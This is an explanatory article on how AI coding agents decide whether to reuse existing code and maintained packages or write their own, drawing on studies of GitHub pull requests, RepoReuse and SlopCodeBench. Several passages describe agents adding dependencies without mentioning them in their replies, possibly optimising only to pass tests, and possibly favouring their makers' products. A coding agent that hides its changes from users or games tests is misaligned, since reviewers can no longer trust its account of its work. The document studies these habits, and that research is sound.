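# When coding agents should reuse maintained dependencies and when they should write their own code

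## What does a coding agent decide when it needs a piece of functionality?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project), edits those files and runs commands to complete a programming task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used products that pair a model with a harness. A typical request names a feature, such as a login page, and lets the agent decide how to build it. The agent will need functions for smaller tasks, such as hashing a password or turning text into a date. For each one, it may use a function already in the project, load one that somebody else maintains, or write its own.

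Software engineers call this choice "build versus buy", although most of the libraries they adopt are free. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) uses "buy" for adopting an external library from a public registry and "build" for writing custom code without one. These terms are useful, but they leave out other options, such as calling Python's own date parser or a helper function the program's developers wrote last year. The options also differ in who repairs the code when a fault turns up two years later, which the two terms don't capture.

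### How a package reaches a program

A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for others to use, and a dependency is outside code that a project declares and installs instead of writing it. Russ Cox, who worked on dependency support for the Go programming language, explains in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019) that a project with a dependency hands the design, writing, testing, debugging and maintenance of that code to someone else, often a stranger. Tools install packages by name from a public service called a registry. JavaScript's main registry is npm, and the tool that installs from it is also called npm. Python's main registry is PyPI, and the usual tool is pip.

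Two files in the repository keep track of the project's dependencies. The first, the manifest (`package.json` in JavaScript, often `requirements.txt` in Python), lists the packages the project needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions. These ranges rely on a convention set out in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, which gives each version three numbers. Maintainers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for a compatible addition and the first one for a change that may break existing users' code. In an example from *The package-lock.json guide*, a manifest asks for fastify at `^5.6.0`, so a later install may bring in 5.7.0 or 5.8.1, but not 6.0.0. Maintainers sometimes break the convention by accident and release an incompatible change under a version number that signals compatibility.

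The lockfile determines exactly which code the package manager installs. According to npm's documentation, *package-lock.json* records the exact set of packages from one install, with each package's version, the address it came from and a cryptographic hash of its contents. Developers commit the file to the repository so that colleagues and servers install the same code.

That set is nearly always larger than the manifest. For example, a Python project that installs dateutil, a package for handling dates, also gets a small compatibility package named six, because dateutil's source code imports it. Dateutil is a direct dependency, and six is a transitive one, installed only because another dependency needs it. Cox observes that many developers have never looked at the full list of what they depend on.

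A security flaw found in a package usually leads to an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and the first fixed version, if one exists. A version is known-vulnerable if its flaw was already public when someone chose it. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, test for this by comparing each version in a code change with the advisories that predate the change. Publishing an advisory does not fix the software that uses the package. In Cox's account of the 2017 Equifax breach, the maintainers of Apache Struts released a patched version on March 7, the day the flaw became public, and Equifax received a warning the next day. Its scans missed a group of public-facing web servers, which attackers found on May 13.

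### Why programmers came to favour reuse

For decades, software reuse was "only a lofty goal", as Cox writes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*. Programmers had to find, download and update each library by hand, which was worth the trouble for large, difficult code such as the zlib compression library but not for small pieces. Package managers removed almost all of that work. By January 2019 npm offered more than 750,000 packages. Cox's example, escape-string-regexp, contains a single function of a few lines, yet almost a thousand other npm packages named it as a direct dependency, and 30% of the registry relied on it at least indirectly. There were good reasons for this habit besides convenience, since a popular package has had many users to find its bugs and one fix reaches everyone who upgrades.

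The older objection is that a package of a few lines is more trouble to depend on than to write. The usual example is left-pad, a JavaScript function with an eight-line body that pads the left side of text to a given length. On March 22, 2016, its author, Azer Koçulu, removed left-pad and 272 other packages from the npm registry after losing a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the package name "kik". npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute. Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes, but installs kept failing because projects such as Babel depended on left-pad through another package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours. A lockfile would not have helped, because it stores a package's address but not its code. npm has since tightened its removal rules, and btw.media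 reports that packages can generally be withdrawn only within 72 hours, so a repeat of this accident is unlikely. The objection is still made, and Cox quotes the version that Go programmers use: "A little copying is better than a little dependency."

### How an agent adds a package

To add a dependency, an agent writes an import line in the source code and runs an install command in the terminal. With npm, the command also updates the manifest and the lockfile, but with pip it does not update `requirements.txt`, so the agent has to edit that file too or the program will fail on another machine. In Python, the name in the import line may also differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, `import dateutil` needs the package `python-dateutil`.

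An agent can do all of this without telling the user. In an example from Lulla and colleagues, a developer asks for authentication and the agent writes `import bcrypt` or runs `pip3 install passlib` (both packages hash passwords) without mentioning it in its reply. If nobody reads the code change closely, the new dependency may go unnoticed until a security audit or a licence check. Older autocomplete assistants also suggested imports, but the developer had to accept each one. The example doesn't show how often agents add dependencies without saying so, which the researchers plan to measure.

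When a coding agent runs a single install command, it makes several decisions at once. Singla and colleagues list these as whether to use an outside library at all, whether one already in the project would do, which package to take, which version, and how to write the choice into the manifest. Tests that check only whether the program works will miss many bad decisions, because a program can run well with a redundant package or a version with a known flaw.

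### Dates, identifiers and signatures

Three ordinary requirements show how much depends on the function in question.

ISO 8601 is the international standard for writing dates and times as text. In programs, it usually appears in the form `2011-11-04T00:05:23Z`, where the Z stands for universal time. The same moment can also be written as `20111104T000523Z`, and `2011-W01-2` is a valid way to write the second day of the first week of 2011. The standard also allows 24:00 for midnight, which dateutil's parser converts to 00:00 on the following day. A parser for the common form takes only a few lines, while dateutil's takes several hundred, including comments, and still doesn't support some of the standard, such as fractions of an hour.

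Web applications also need short random identifiers, for instance to make links that strangers cannot guess. Many JavaScript projects install a package named nanoid for this. Singla and Davis (2026) had an agent replace nanoid with local code, and the replacement they print is about a dozen lines long. It takes 21 bytes from JavaScript's built-in cryptographic random generator and uses the lowest six bits of each to pick one of 64 characters. A byte has 256 possible values, a multiple of 64, so every character is equally likely, and the whole identifier carries 21 × 6 = 126 bits of randomness. There is little to get wrong except the choice of generator, since an ordinary one may produce output that an attacker can predict.

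A webhook is an automated message from another service, such as a notice from GitHub that someone has pushed new code. Anyone who learns the receiving address can send a forgery, so the receiver needs to check each message's signature. In the scheme described in GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, GitHub and the receiver share a secret. GitHub uses the secret to compute a signature for each message with HMAC-SHA256, and sends the signature with the message. An outsider cannot feasibly compute the signature without the secret. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the two signatures match.

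The last step is easy to get wrong. An ordinary `==` comparison may stop at the first character that differs, so its running time can reveal how much of a forged signature was correct. GitHub tells developers never to use `==` here and to use a constant-time comparison instead. In a functional test, code that uses `==` still accepts every genuine message and rejects every forged one, so the test does not catch the mistake. Other services sign with a private key and publish the matching public key. For that kind of task, Singla and colleagues would count any hand-written cryptography as unsafe.

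### The options, and who repairs each one

An agent that has to parse a date in a Python project can do it in seven ways. The function name in the first row is invented.

| Option | What it looks like for date parsing | Who fixes a later fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code already in the repository | Call the project's own `parse_timestamp(text)` | The project's developers, once for every caller |
| Standard library | `datetime.fromisoformat(text)` | Python's developers; the fix comes with a new Python release |
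| Dependency already installed | `dateutil.parser.isoparse(text)` | Dateutil's maintainers; the project upgrades |
| New package | `pip install iso8601`, then `iso8601.parse_date(text)` | The package's maintainers; the project has one more package to watch |
| Hosted service | Send the text to a provider over the network and read the reply | The provider, on its own schedule |
| Vendoring | Copy dateutil's parser into the repository | Dateutil's maintainers write the fix; the project must copy it in |
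| Bespoke code | Write a new parsing function | The project's developers, alone |

The standard library is the set of modules that come with a programming language. Using it for dates requires no installation, but the agent has to know which Python version the project runs and what its dates look like. Until version 3.11, released on October 24, 2022, Python's `fromisoformat` read only the formats that Python's own date functions could write. A developer explained on Python's issue tracker in 2020 that the team had deliberately kept it minimal at first, and the documentation of the time referred readers to dateutil for anything more. Since version 3.11, `fromisoformat` has accepted most of the ISO 8601 date standard, so an agent that learned from older code may use dateutil out of habit. Dateutil may still be the right choice, because `fromisoformat` rejects a bare year and month such as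 `2011-11`, which dateutil accepts.

The same is largely true of the difference between an installed dependency and a new one. In a sample task from Singla and colleagues, the agent must repair failing ISO 8601 tests in a project that already has dateutil, without adding dependencies. The agent passes if it calls dateutil and fails if it adds another date package or writes a parser by hand. The new package in the table, pyiso8601, would be a weak choice on a recent Python anyway. According to its documentation, it handles only the most common ISO 8601 forms, and Python's built-in parser is among the more complete alternatives.

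A hosted service makes sense for sending email or taking payments, where the provider runs systems the project could not run itself, but not for handling dates. The provider can fix a fault without the project having to do anything. It can also change its prices, go offline or shut down, and each call sends it data from the project.

Vendoring means copying a library's source code into the repository. It protects a project from a left-pad removal because installation no longer fetches the code from the registry. Copying can be awkward when a file depends on other code. Dateutil's parser file, for example, imports the six library and another part of dateutil, so a copy of that file will not run unless the project supplies both. pip has an unusual reason to vendor its libraries, since people repair broken Python packages by running pip, and a pip with a broken dependency could not repair itself.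 pip's *Vendoring Policy* requires released copies, a licence file for each, a list of exact versions and no changes beyond those needed for vendoring. These rules keep upgrades close to mechanical, but pip's developers concede that vendoring still complicates security updates.

Bespoke code is written for one project, which must maintain it alone. It avoids adding a third-party package and can include only what the project needs. However, Singla and Davis point out that a generated replacement does not automatically inherit later security fixes from the package it replaced. Before pip adopted outside libraries, it had its own code for checking the identity of secure websites, because Python's standard library then lacked such a check. That code had bugs similar to those in two popular libraries, requests and urllib3, and pip's developers had to find and fix theirs separately. Those developers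 had written the code and knew it was there, but when an agent writes a date parser in the middle of a larger task, the person who has to repair it may never have read it.

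## What do agents choose when nobody tells them?

Most of the evidence from real projects comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository that the project's developers review and then merge or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub. Researchers mostly use a subset that includes the changed lines. It has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks.

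The dataset is already old. Its pull requests date from December 24, 2024 to August 4, 2025, according to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), so they show the agents of early and mid-2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 65%, and Claude Code only 459. Li and his co-authors recognised agents by account names, labels and traces in the commit data, so the dataset misses agent-generated code that developers submitted without any of these marks.

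### Imports and new dependencies on GitHub

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined the 26,760 pull requests in this smaller set that came from TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C# projects. They searched each change for new import lines and new manifest entries. They did not count imports that were already in the file or imports of the project's own code.

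Agents added at least one library import in 29.5% of the pull requests. The rate was 40.0% in TypeScript and JavaScript and 12.6% in Go, which has a broad standard library and whose programmers tend to avoid outside packages. Agents imported external libraries in 21.8% of pull requests but added a new dependency in only 345 pull requests, or 1.3%. So at most 6% of the pull requests that imported an external library also added a new dependency. The rest presumably used packages the project already had.

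The low rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents are reluctant to add packages. A popular repository already has most of the libraries it needs, so an agent fixing a bug there seldom has to add another. Twist and Zhang point out that nobody has established how often a good developer would import a library in such work, so we can't tell from the figures whether agents import libraries too often or too rarely.

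The 345 pull requests added 2,128 packages, an average of about six each. Many of these came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects. The most common additions included testing and development tools, such as pytest in Python and xUnit in C#. Agents stated a version for 75% of the added packages, ranging from 100% in TypeScript and Go to 47% in C#. But Singla and colleagues found that agents in the same dataset chose known-vulnerable versions somewhat more often than human developers did.

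### Why 45% and 1.3% can both be right

Singla and colleagues also found 53,277 dependency changes in the 33,596 agent pull requests. Of these, 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version updates. Updates made up only 15.8% of the dependency changes in the human pull requests from the same repositories.

The 45% is a share of dependency changes, while Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of pull requests, so both can be true. For example, if 99 out of 100 pull requests leave the dependencies alone and the last one adds nine packages, removes six and updates five, additions make up 45% of the dependency changes, although only 1% of the pull requests add anything.

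This doesn't settle everything, because the raw counts differ too. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 added packages (45% of 53,277), eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems and all 33,596 pull requests, which must explain part of the gap. But Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for an ecosystem known for its many small packages. Both teams used text patterns to find the changes. Twist and Zhang's patterns may have missed additions, or Singla and colleagues' may have counted too many. If the larger count is right and each pull request that added dependencies added six packages, about 12% of pull requests added at least one. The 1.3% is therefore best read as a low estimate.

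### Claude Code on new projects

An agent has more freedom in a project that has just started. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested this with four small starter projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python service, an application that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. Both authors work at Amplifying, which studies how agents choose developer tools and sells private benchmarks to the companies that make those tools.

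Ong and Vikati used open requests such as "add user authentication" or "i need a database, what should i use", none of which named a tool. The requests covered 20 categories, with five wordings for each. They ran each request three times on each of three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and restored the project to its original state between prompts. This produced 2,430 responses. Other instances of Claude Code then read the responses and identified the main tool in 2,073 of them.

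The main choice was a custom solution in 252 of those 2,073, or 12%. Custom solutions appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. Both figures circulate, but they measure different things. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* later described the 12 as categories where a custom solution was the top pick, but custom code came first only in feature flags (69% of picks), authentication (48%) and, narrowly, real-time updates (21%). Feature flags are switches that turn a feature on for some users without a new release. In payments, Claude Code chose the payment company Stripe 91% of the time, and the few custom answers were mock-ups.

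Ong and Vikati's "custom" category also includes code built on outside libraries. They class every login system for the Python service as custom, but Claude Code built these systems with passlib to hash passwords and python-jose to handle signed tokens, instead of using a ready-made authentication product. Lulla and colleagues would have classed these answers as "buy", because they count any outside library that way. Some of the sorting was also wrong. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom picks by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine, which would lower the overall custom share to about 10% if no custom answers were missed elsewhere.

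The tools that models preferred changed quickly from one model to the next. Among tools that connect a JavaScript program to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its answers and Drizzle in the rest. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 chose Celery 100% of the time. Neither Opus model ever chose it, and they often used a feature built into the project's web framework instead. Each percentage is based on at most 15 responses, so the smaller differences mean little, but a drop from 100% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

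### Newer models write more of it themselves

Amplifying repeated the same prompts with two newer models. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, gives the share of custom picks for all five:

| Model | Training data up to | All categories | Caching | Authentication | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% | 52% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% | 50% | 64% |
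| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% | 50% | 75% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% | 64% | 71% |

(The February report gave 9.5%, 10.2% and 11.4% for the first three models because it divided by all responses, including those without a clear pick.)

The overall share nearly doubled, but unevenly. Custom code was already common in feature flags and stayed so, while in caching it went from nothing to more than half. A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again, and many projects run a separate server called Redis for this. Asked to "add caching" to the Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in the program's own memory, explained that this was enough for a service running as a single process, and made it easy to replace with Redis later.

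Fable 5 wrote a custom cache 16 times, and each time it included a note naming Redis as the later replacement. That is a sensible answer for a small project, though a developer may not notice the note when the service grows. Across all categories, Fable 5 named a specific product to move to in about a third of its custom solutions.

Codex behaves similarly. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared the two agents in March 2026, using identical prompts in five projects and 12 categories. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 chose a custom solution in 33% of its picks, and Codex with GPT-5.3 did so in 28%. These shares aren't comparable with February's 12%, because most of the categories were new and local code is the natural choice in some of them. In authorization, for example, which controls what each user may do, Claude Code chose custom code in 81% of its answers and Codex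 in 55%.

The agents differed more in which brands they chose. Claude Code recommended Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of the relevant answers, while Codex recommended it in 13%. Codex picked Statsig, a feature-flag product that OpenAI had acquired, in 27%, and Claude Code never did. Ong warns that this does not prove deliberate steering, since documentation and training data could produce the same pattern. The link to ownership is clearer in Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which are built around OpenAI's services. Amplifying (2026) found that they default to OpenAI's own platform when they build applications.

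### Models that only write code

Studies of models without tools, mostly older ones, found what looks like the opposite habit. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks that came with reference solutions. The models kept importing the same few popular libraries, including NumPy, a large package for numerical work. When a model imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't use it in 35 to 45% of cases, depending on the model. One task asks for lists of random integers and the average of each, which Python's standard library can handle easily.

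A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so not all of those imports were needless. The main prompt also told the models to use at least one external library. To check whether this affected the results, Twist and colleagues repeated the test on two models with different prompts. Making the library optional, or not mentioning it, barely changed the results. Only telling the models to use the standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary clearly reduced the imports.

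In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The answers imported 87 different libraries, of which 54% were third-party and 41% were part of the standard library. These percentages count each library once, however often it was imported, so they do not show how often the models relied on outside code. Some of the questions were also about a particular library, which left the models little choice.

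The agents on GitHub used 3,988 different external libraries, while each model in the study by Twist and colleagues used 32 to 39. Twist and Zhang suggest that the context of a project encourages variety. A simpler explanation is that developers had already chosen the libraries in the 1,832 repositories and the agents used those. A model that only writes text also never has to install what it imports, so an extra package adds no work.

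### What might explain these choices

Of the possible influences on an agent's choice, the surrounding project has the best evidence. In Amplifying's tests of Fable 5, the most common choice changed with the project in 13 of the 20 categories. For sending email, Fable 5 usually wrote its own code in the Python service, which can contact a mail server directly. In the Next.js application, it usually picked Resend, a hosted service, on the assumption that the application would run on a platform that can't keep a mail server connection open.

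Small changes in prompt wording usually don't change the tool an agent chooses most often. Ong and Vikati found that, on average, 76% of the five wordings in a category led to the same top tool. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, because identical prompts gave the same tool in all three runs only 73% of the time. Wording that presupposes an answer has a much larger effect. When the prompt asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose the product PostHog in all nine runs, while 32 of its other 36 picks in that category were custom code. Choices also changed with the prompt's language when Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked two Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5 60 questions in English and again in Chinese.

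Ong calls training data the biggest driver of these choices. This is plausible, since a model has to learn somewhere that a tool exists. But he cites the stability of choices across prompt wordings, which only shows that wording has little effect. The shift from Prisma to Drizzle is hard to explain by newer data alone, because by Amplifying's dates all three models had training data up to August 2025. The models may still have differed in their mix of data, or in the later training that shapes their behaviour. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share a later cutoff and have nearly the same custom share, but they also come from the same company in the same period, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the training methods. Changes to Claude Code between the February and June runs could also have contributed.

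Blocked network access may plausibly explain some of the low rate of new dependencies, but nobody has tested this directly. Codex's cloud version runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where the network is off while the agent works, so it can't simply download a new package. Since Codex opened most of the pull requests in the AIDev subset, this may have reduced the number of new dependencies there. Twist and Zhang also suspect that trouble with installation explains part of the low rate, but they report their counts by language, not by agent. Ong acknowledges that he has not isolated the effect. Blocked access can't explain the rise in Claude Code's custom solutions, because Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine and installed packages in the same tests.

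A related obstacle to using hosted services is that someone has to open an account. In one answer, Fable 5's stated reason for writing a login system was that the hosted alternative needed an account and keys that only the user could create. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of the real one, and Fable 5 chose Stripe for every payment task even though Stripe also needs an account.

The last possible explanation is that agents aim only to pass tests. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents solve 242 programming problems with a library written by other agents, an established human-written library, or no library. Agents without a library passed 86.4% of the tests, about as many as the best group with one. The established libraries made the programs much simpler but added $0.14 to the cost of each problem. An agent that aims only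 to pass tests at low cost would therefore do better to ignore the library. The researchers deliberately chose problems that can be solved without a library, so the result may differ for harder functions such as cryptography.

This shows that tests alone give no incentive to reuse code, but not that training on tests caused the agents' habit of rewriting it. Missing instructions can't be the whole cause. Orlanski and colleagues told the agents to read the library's documentation and keep their own programs to a thin layer on top of the library, but the agents still rewrote functions it already had.

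## Do agents reuse the code already in a repository?

Twist and Zhang's counts from GitHub leave out imports of a project's own code, so they don't measure how often agents call functions that the project already has. Calling an existing function is often the easiest option, since it is already written and maintained and there is nothing to install. An agent that overlooks such a function leaves the project with two pieces of code that do the same job.

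### What a second copy costs

Suppose a project contains this function, which reads a date and time and converts it to universal time:

```python
def parse_timestamp(text):
    moment = datetime.fromisoformat(text.strip())
    if moment.tzinfo is None:
        moment = moment.replace(tzinfo=timezone.utc)
    return moment.astimezone(timezone.utc)
```

A repository's `parse_timestamp` function assumes universal time if the text gives no time zone. An agent working on invoices doesn't find the function and writes its own version, `to_utc`, with the same assumption. A year later, the developers learn that one supplier sends local times without a zone, and they correct `parse_timestamp`. The invoices are still wrong because `to_utc` still assumes universal time, and no error message appears.

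Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *More Code, Less Reuse* that a developer may fix the original code and miss the copy. They cite earlier research that found that inconsistent changes to copied code are a major source of defects. Copies also take up developers' time when nothing is broken. Bill Harding runs GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), he describes the pain of finding five implementations that are "similar yet different". The next developer has to work out which one to call and whether the differences are deliberate.

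### How tools find duplicates

Programmers call duplicated pieces of code clones. An exact clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments, and a renamed clone also has different names in the code. *Index-Based Type-3 Clone Detection* (Tronicek, 2026) deals with near-miss clones, which may also differ slightly in structure, such as by an extra check. A semantic clone does the same job with different code. Huang and colleagues expect language models to produce mostly semantic clones, because a model writes each version from scratch while people tend to copy and paste.

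The simplest tools compare text. GitClear counts a duplicate when five or more meaningful lines in a row repeat. `parse_timestamp` has five meaningful lines, so an exact copy counts, but if the agent changes the name in the first line, only four lines match and the copy isn't counted.

Other tools turn the code into a syntax tree, which records its structure, for example that a function sets a variable, checks a condition and returns a value. A tool that ignores the names in the tree will match a renamed clone to its original, but it will have trouble matching a semantic clone, whose tree may look quite different.

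Another method compares the functions that each piece of code calls. Two date parsers that both call `fromisoformat` and `astimezone` probably do related work, even if their structures differ. This method misses a parser that takes the text apart by hand, and it can wrongly match two functions that use the same helpers for different purposes.

### The RepoReuse benchmark

The most direct test of whether agents reuse a repository's code is *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). It introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark built from five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. The benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks, and each task requires a new file with three functions.

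To create each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the calls from one internal function to the next, picked a few related functions, and wrote a task and a reference solution that builds on them. Each task has about 11 tests. The pipeline ran the reference solution to get the correct outputs for these tests and checked that the solution called the chosen functions. The task description doesn't name the repository functions, so the agent has to find them.

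Each task starts a new session without the earlier conversation, but the agent's earlier files stay in the repository. From the second task on, the instructions list the functions the agent has already written, explain what each one returns, and encourage the agent to reuse them. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, but no Claude models. They ran each model in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Each of the eight combinations attempted 375 tasks, for a total of 3,000 attempts, which the paper calls turns.

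A small invented example shows how the scoring works. Say the reference solution to the third task calls four existing functions:

| Function | Where it came from | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original repository | Yes | Yes |
| B | Original repository | No | No |
| C | The agent's earlier tasks | Yes | Yes |
| D | The agent's earlier tasks | Yes | No |

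The reuse rate is the share of these functions that the new code calls, which is 50% for both the repository's functions and the agent's own. Recall is the share that the agent read during the task, counting a function as read if the agent saw even one line of it. Recall is 50% for the repository's functions and 100% for the agent's own. So the agent never found B, but it read D and then wrote other code instead of calling it.

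Ma and colleagues count D as rewritten if the agent's new code doesn't call D but does call at least 80% of the functions that D calls, excluding Python's built-in ones. Functions that call fewer than three others can't count as rewritten, so the measure misses many copies of small functions. Once one function has been rewritten, the chain counts as duplicated permanently, because the extra copy stays in the repository.

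All of these results are measured against the reference solution, so an agent that solves the task with a different but equally suitable existing function gets no credit for reusing it.

### Agents read less, but called almost as much

These are the averages over the eight combinations:

| Measure | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant repository functions the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
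| Relevant repository functions its code called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Relevant functions of its own that its code called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents' reading changed the most, but this had little effect on how much they reused the repository's code. Ma and colleagues think that by the fifth task the agents had seen many of the right calls in their own earlier files, so they could repeat a call without opening the function behind it. This saves time, but the agent can't notice if the function has a condition that the new task doesn't meet.

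Agents' reuse of their own functions fell by 8 to 24 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and harness. Reuse varied far more with the model than with the harness. Over all tasks, DeepSeek in OpenCode called 75.7% of the relevant repository functions and 86.4% of its own, while Qwen called about half of the repository functions and about two thirds of its own. Switching harness changed either rate by at most seven percentage points for any one model.

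The share of chains containing a duplicate can only rise as tasks are added, so the increase does not by itself show that the agents got worse at reusing code. If every task carried the same 13.8% risk, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%, of chains would contain a duplicate by the fifth task. This is almost exactly what Ma and colleagues found, so the agents may have rewritten existing code at a steady rate. Even so, about half of the chains had a duplicate after only five tasks, which is a lot given that a real project takes in hundreds of changes.

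Tests would not have revealed any of this. Ma and colleagues report that test pass rates barely changed as the chains went on, though they publish only averages over all five tasks, which range from 71.1% to 91.6%. The study also didn't have people attempt the tasks for comparison. Many of the reference solutions rely on undocumented internal functions, and a programmer new to seaborn might also miss many of them.

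### Why an agent rewrites its own function

The agents are very unlikely to have missed their own functions, because the instructions listed them and the agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant ones in every combination.

Some of the rewriting may have been sensible. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of tasks, depending on the combination, so many of the earlier functions must have had faults. The reuse rate does not distinguish between avoiding a faulty function and ignoring a good one. DeepSeek reused the most and its code passed most often, which fits this explanation, although a stronger model might simply be better at both.

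Faults can't explain every case. In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from its values, and the function passed all its tests. The next task asked for summaries of values centred this way, and its instructions listed the function. DeepSeek read the function's full source but rewrote the same grouping and centring logic. Its new file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, while the reference solution had 68 because it called the earlier function.

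Ma and colleagues then varied what the instructions said about earlier work. They ran this experiment only with Qwen in OpenCode, and the earlier files stayed in the repository throughout.

| What the instructions included | Own functions called | Repository functions read | Duplicated chains by the fifth task | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier tasks | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
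| A list of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| The full source code of earlier files | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse compared with providing nothing, while the full source didn't increase it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of encouragement, because only the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions. All three versions included a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where it made sense, so the extra sentence was a second reminder. It may have mattered because it was next to the list.

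The conditions were identical for the first task, yet the share of duplicated chains after that task ranged from 17.3% to 22.7%. Differences of about five points, such as the one between no information and full source, may therefore be due to chance. The increase in reuse from 30.0% to 67.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

With the list, however, Qwen opened about half as many files and called fewer of the relevant repository functions (50.5%, compared with 58.9% without it). It seems to have treated the list as a guide to everything worth reusing, even though the list covered only Qwen's own work.

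### Programs that agents build from nothing

RepoReuse starts agents from well-organised libraries, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts them with an empty folder and has them keep extending their own program. (Orlanski also led the study of agent-written libraries in the previous section.) The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files, and later stages add other languages and more complex search patterns. The agent sees a description of what the program should do but never sees the tests.

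Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and measured verbosity, which they define as the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. Nearly all of the growth came from structural duplication, which grew by 96% between the start and the end of a run, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

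In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 both abandoned maintained code and duplicated its own. At the first stage, its main function was 38 lines long and read the command-line options with `argparse`, the standard library's module for this. By the eighth stage, the model had replaced `argparse` with its own loop, and the function had grown to 240 lines. Seven options each had the same pair of branches, one for each way of typing the option, with no shared helper.

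For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in these projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, and only 18 of the projects were above the agents' average. Human projects also tend to become more verbose, but much more slowly than the agents' programs. Of the 378 projects with enough history, 68% ended more verbose than they began.

The comparison favours the human projects in some ways, because they had years of review and tidying up, while the agents were told they only needed to solve the specification. When the prompt asked for cleaner code, verbosity dropped by 28% to 36% in the three OpenAI models tested, though it mostly kept rising from that lower starting point. So part of the gap reflects the agents' instructions.

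### Do real projects show the same thing?

It is clear who wrote the duplicates in both benchmarks, but this is harder to tell in real projects because people and agents often work on the same code and are given different tasks.

Huang and colleagues compared 617 pull requests by agents and people in one repository, crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. crewAI had the most pull requests of any repository in the AIDev dataset. They used a model to convert every function into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for functions with similar purposes. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one, leaving out functions that their tool detected as only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match.

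The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that agents duplicated twice as much code. An average score of 0.29 is far below what a copy would get, and a function can't always replace another that resembles it. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances of a high score. Above all, agents and people may have received different tasks. If people asked agents to add another integration like the existing ones, the new code would resemble the old whoever wrote it. Huang and colleagues accept that one repository may not represent others.

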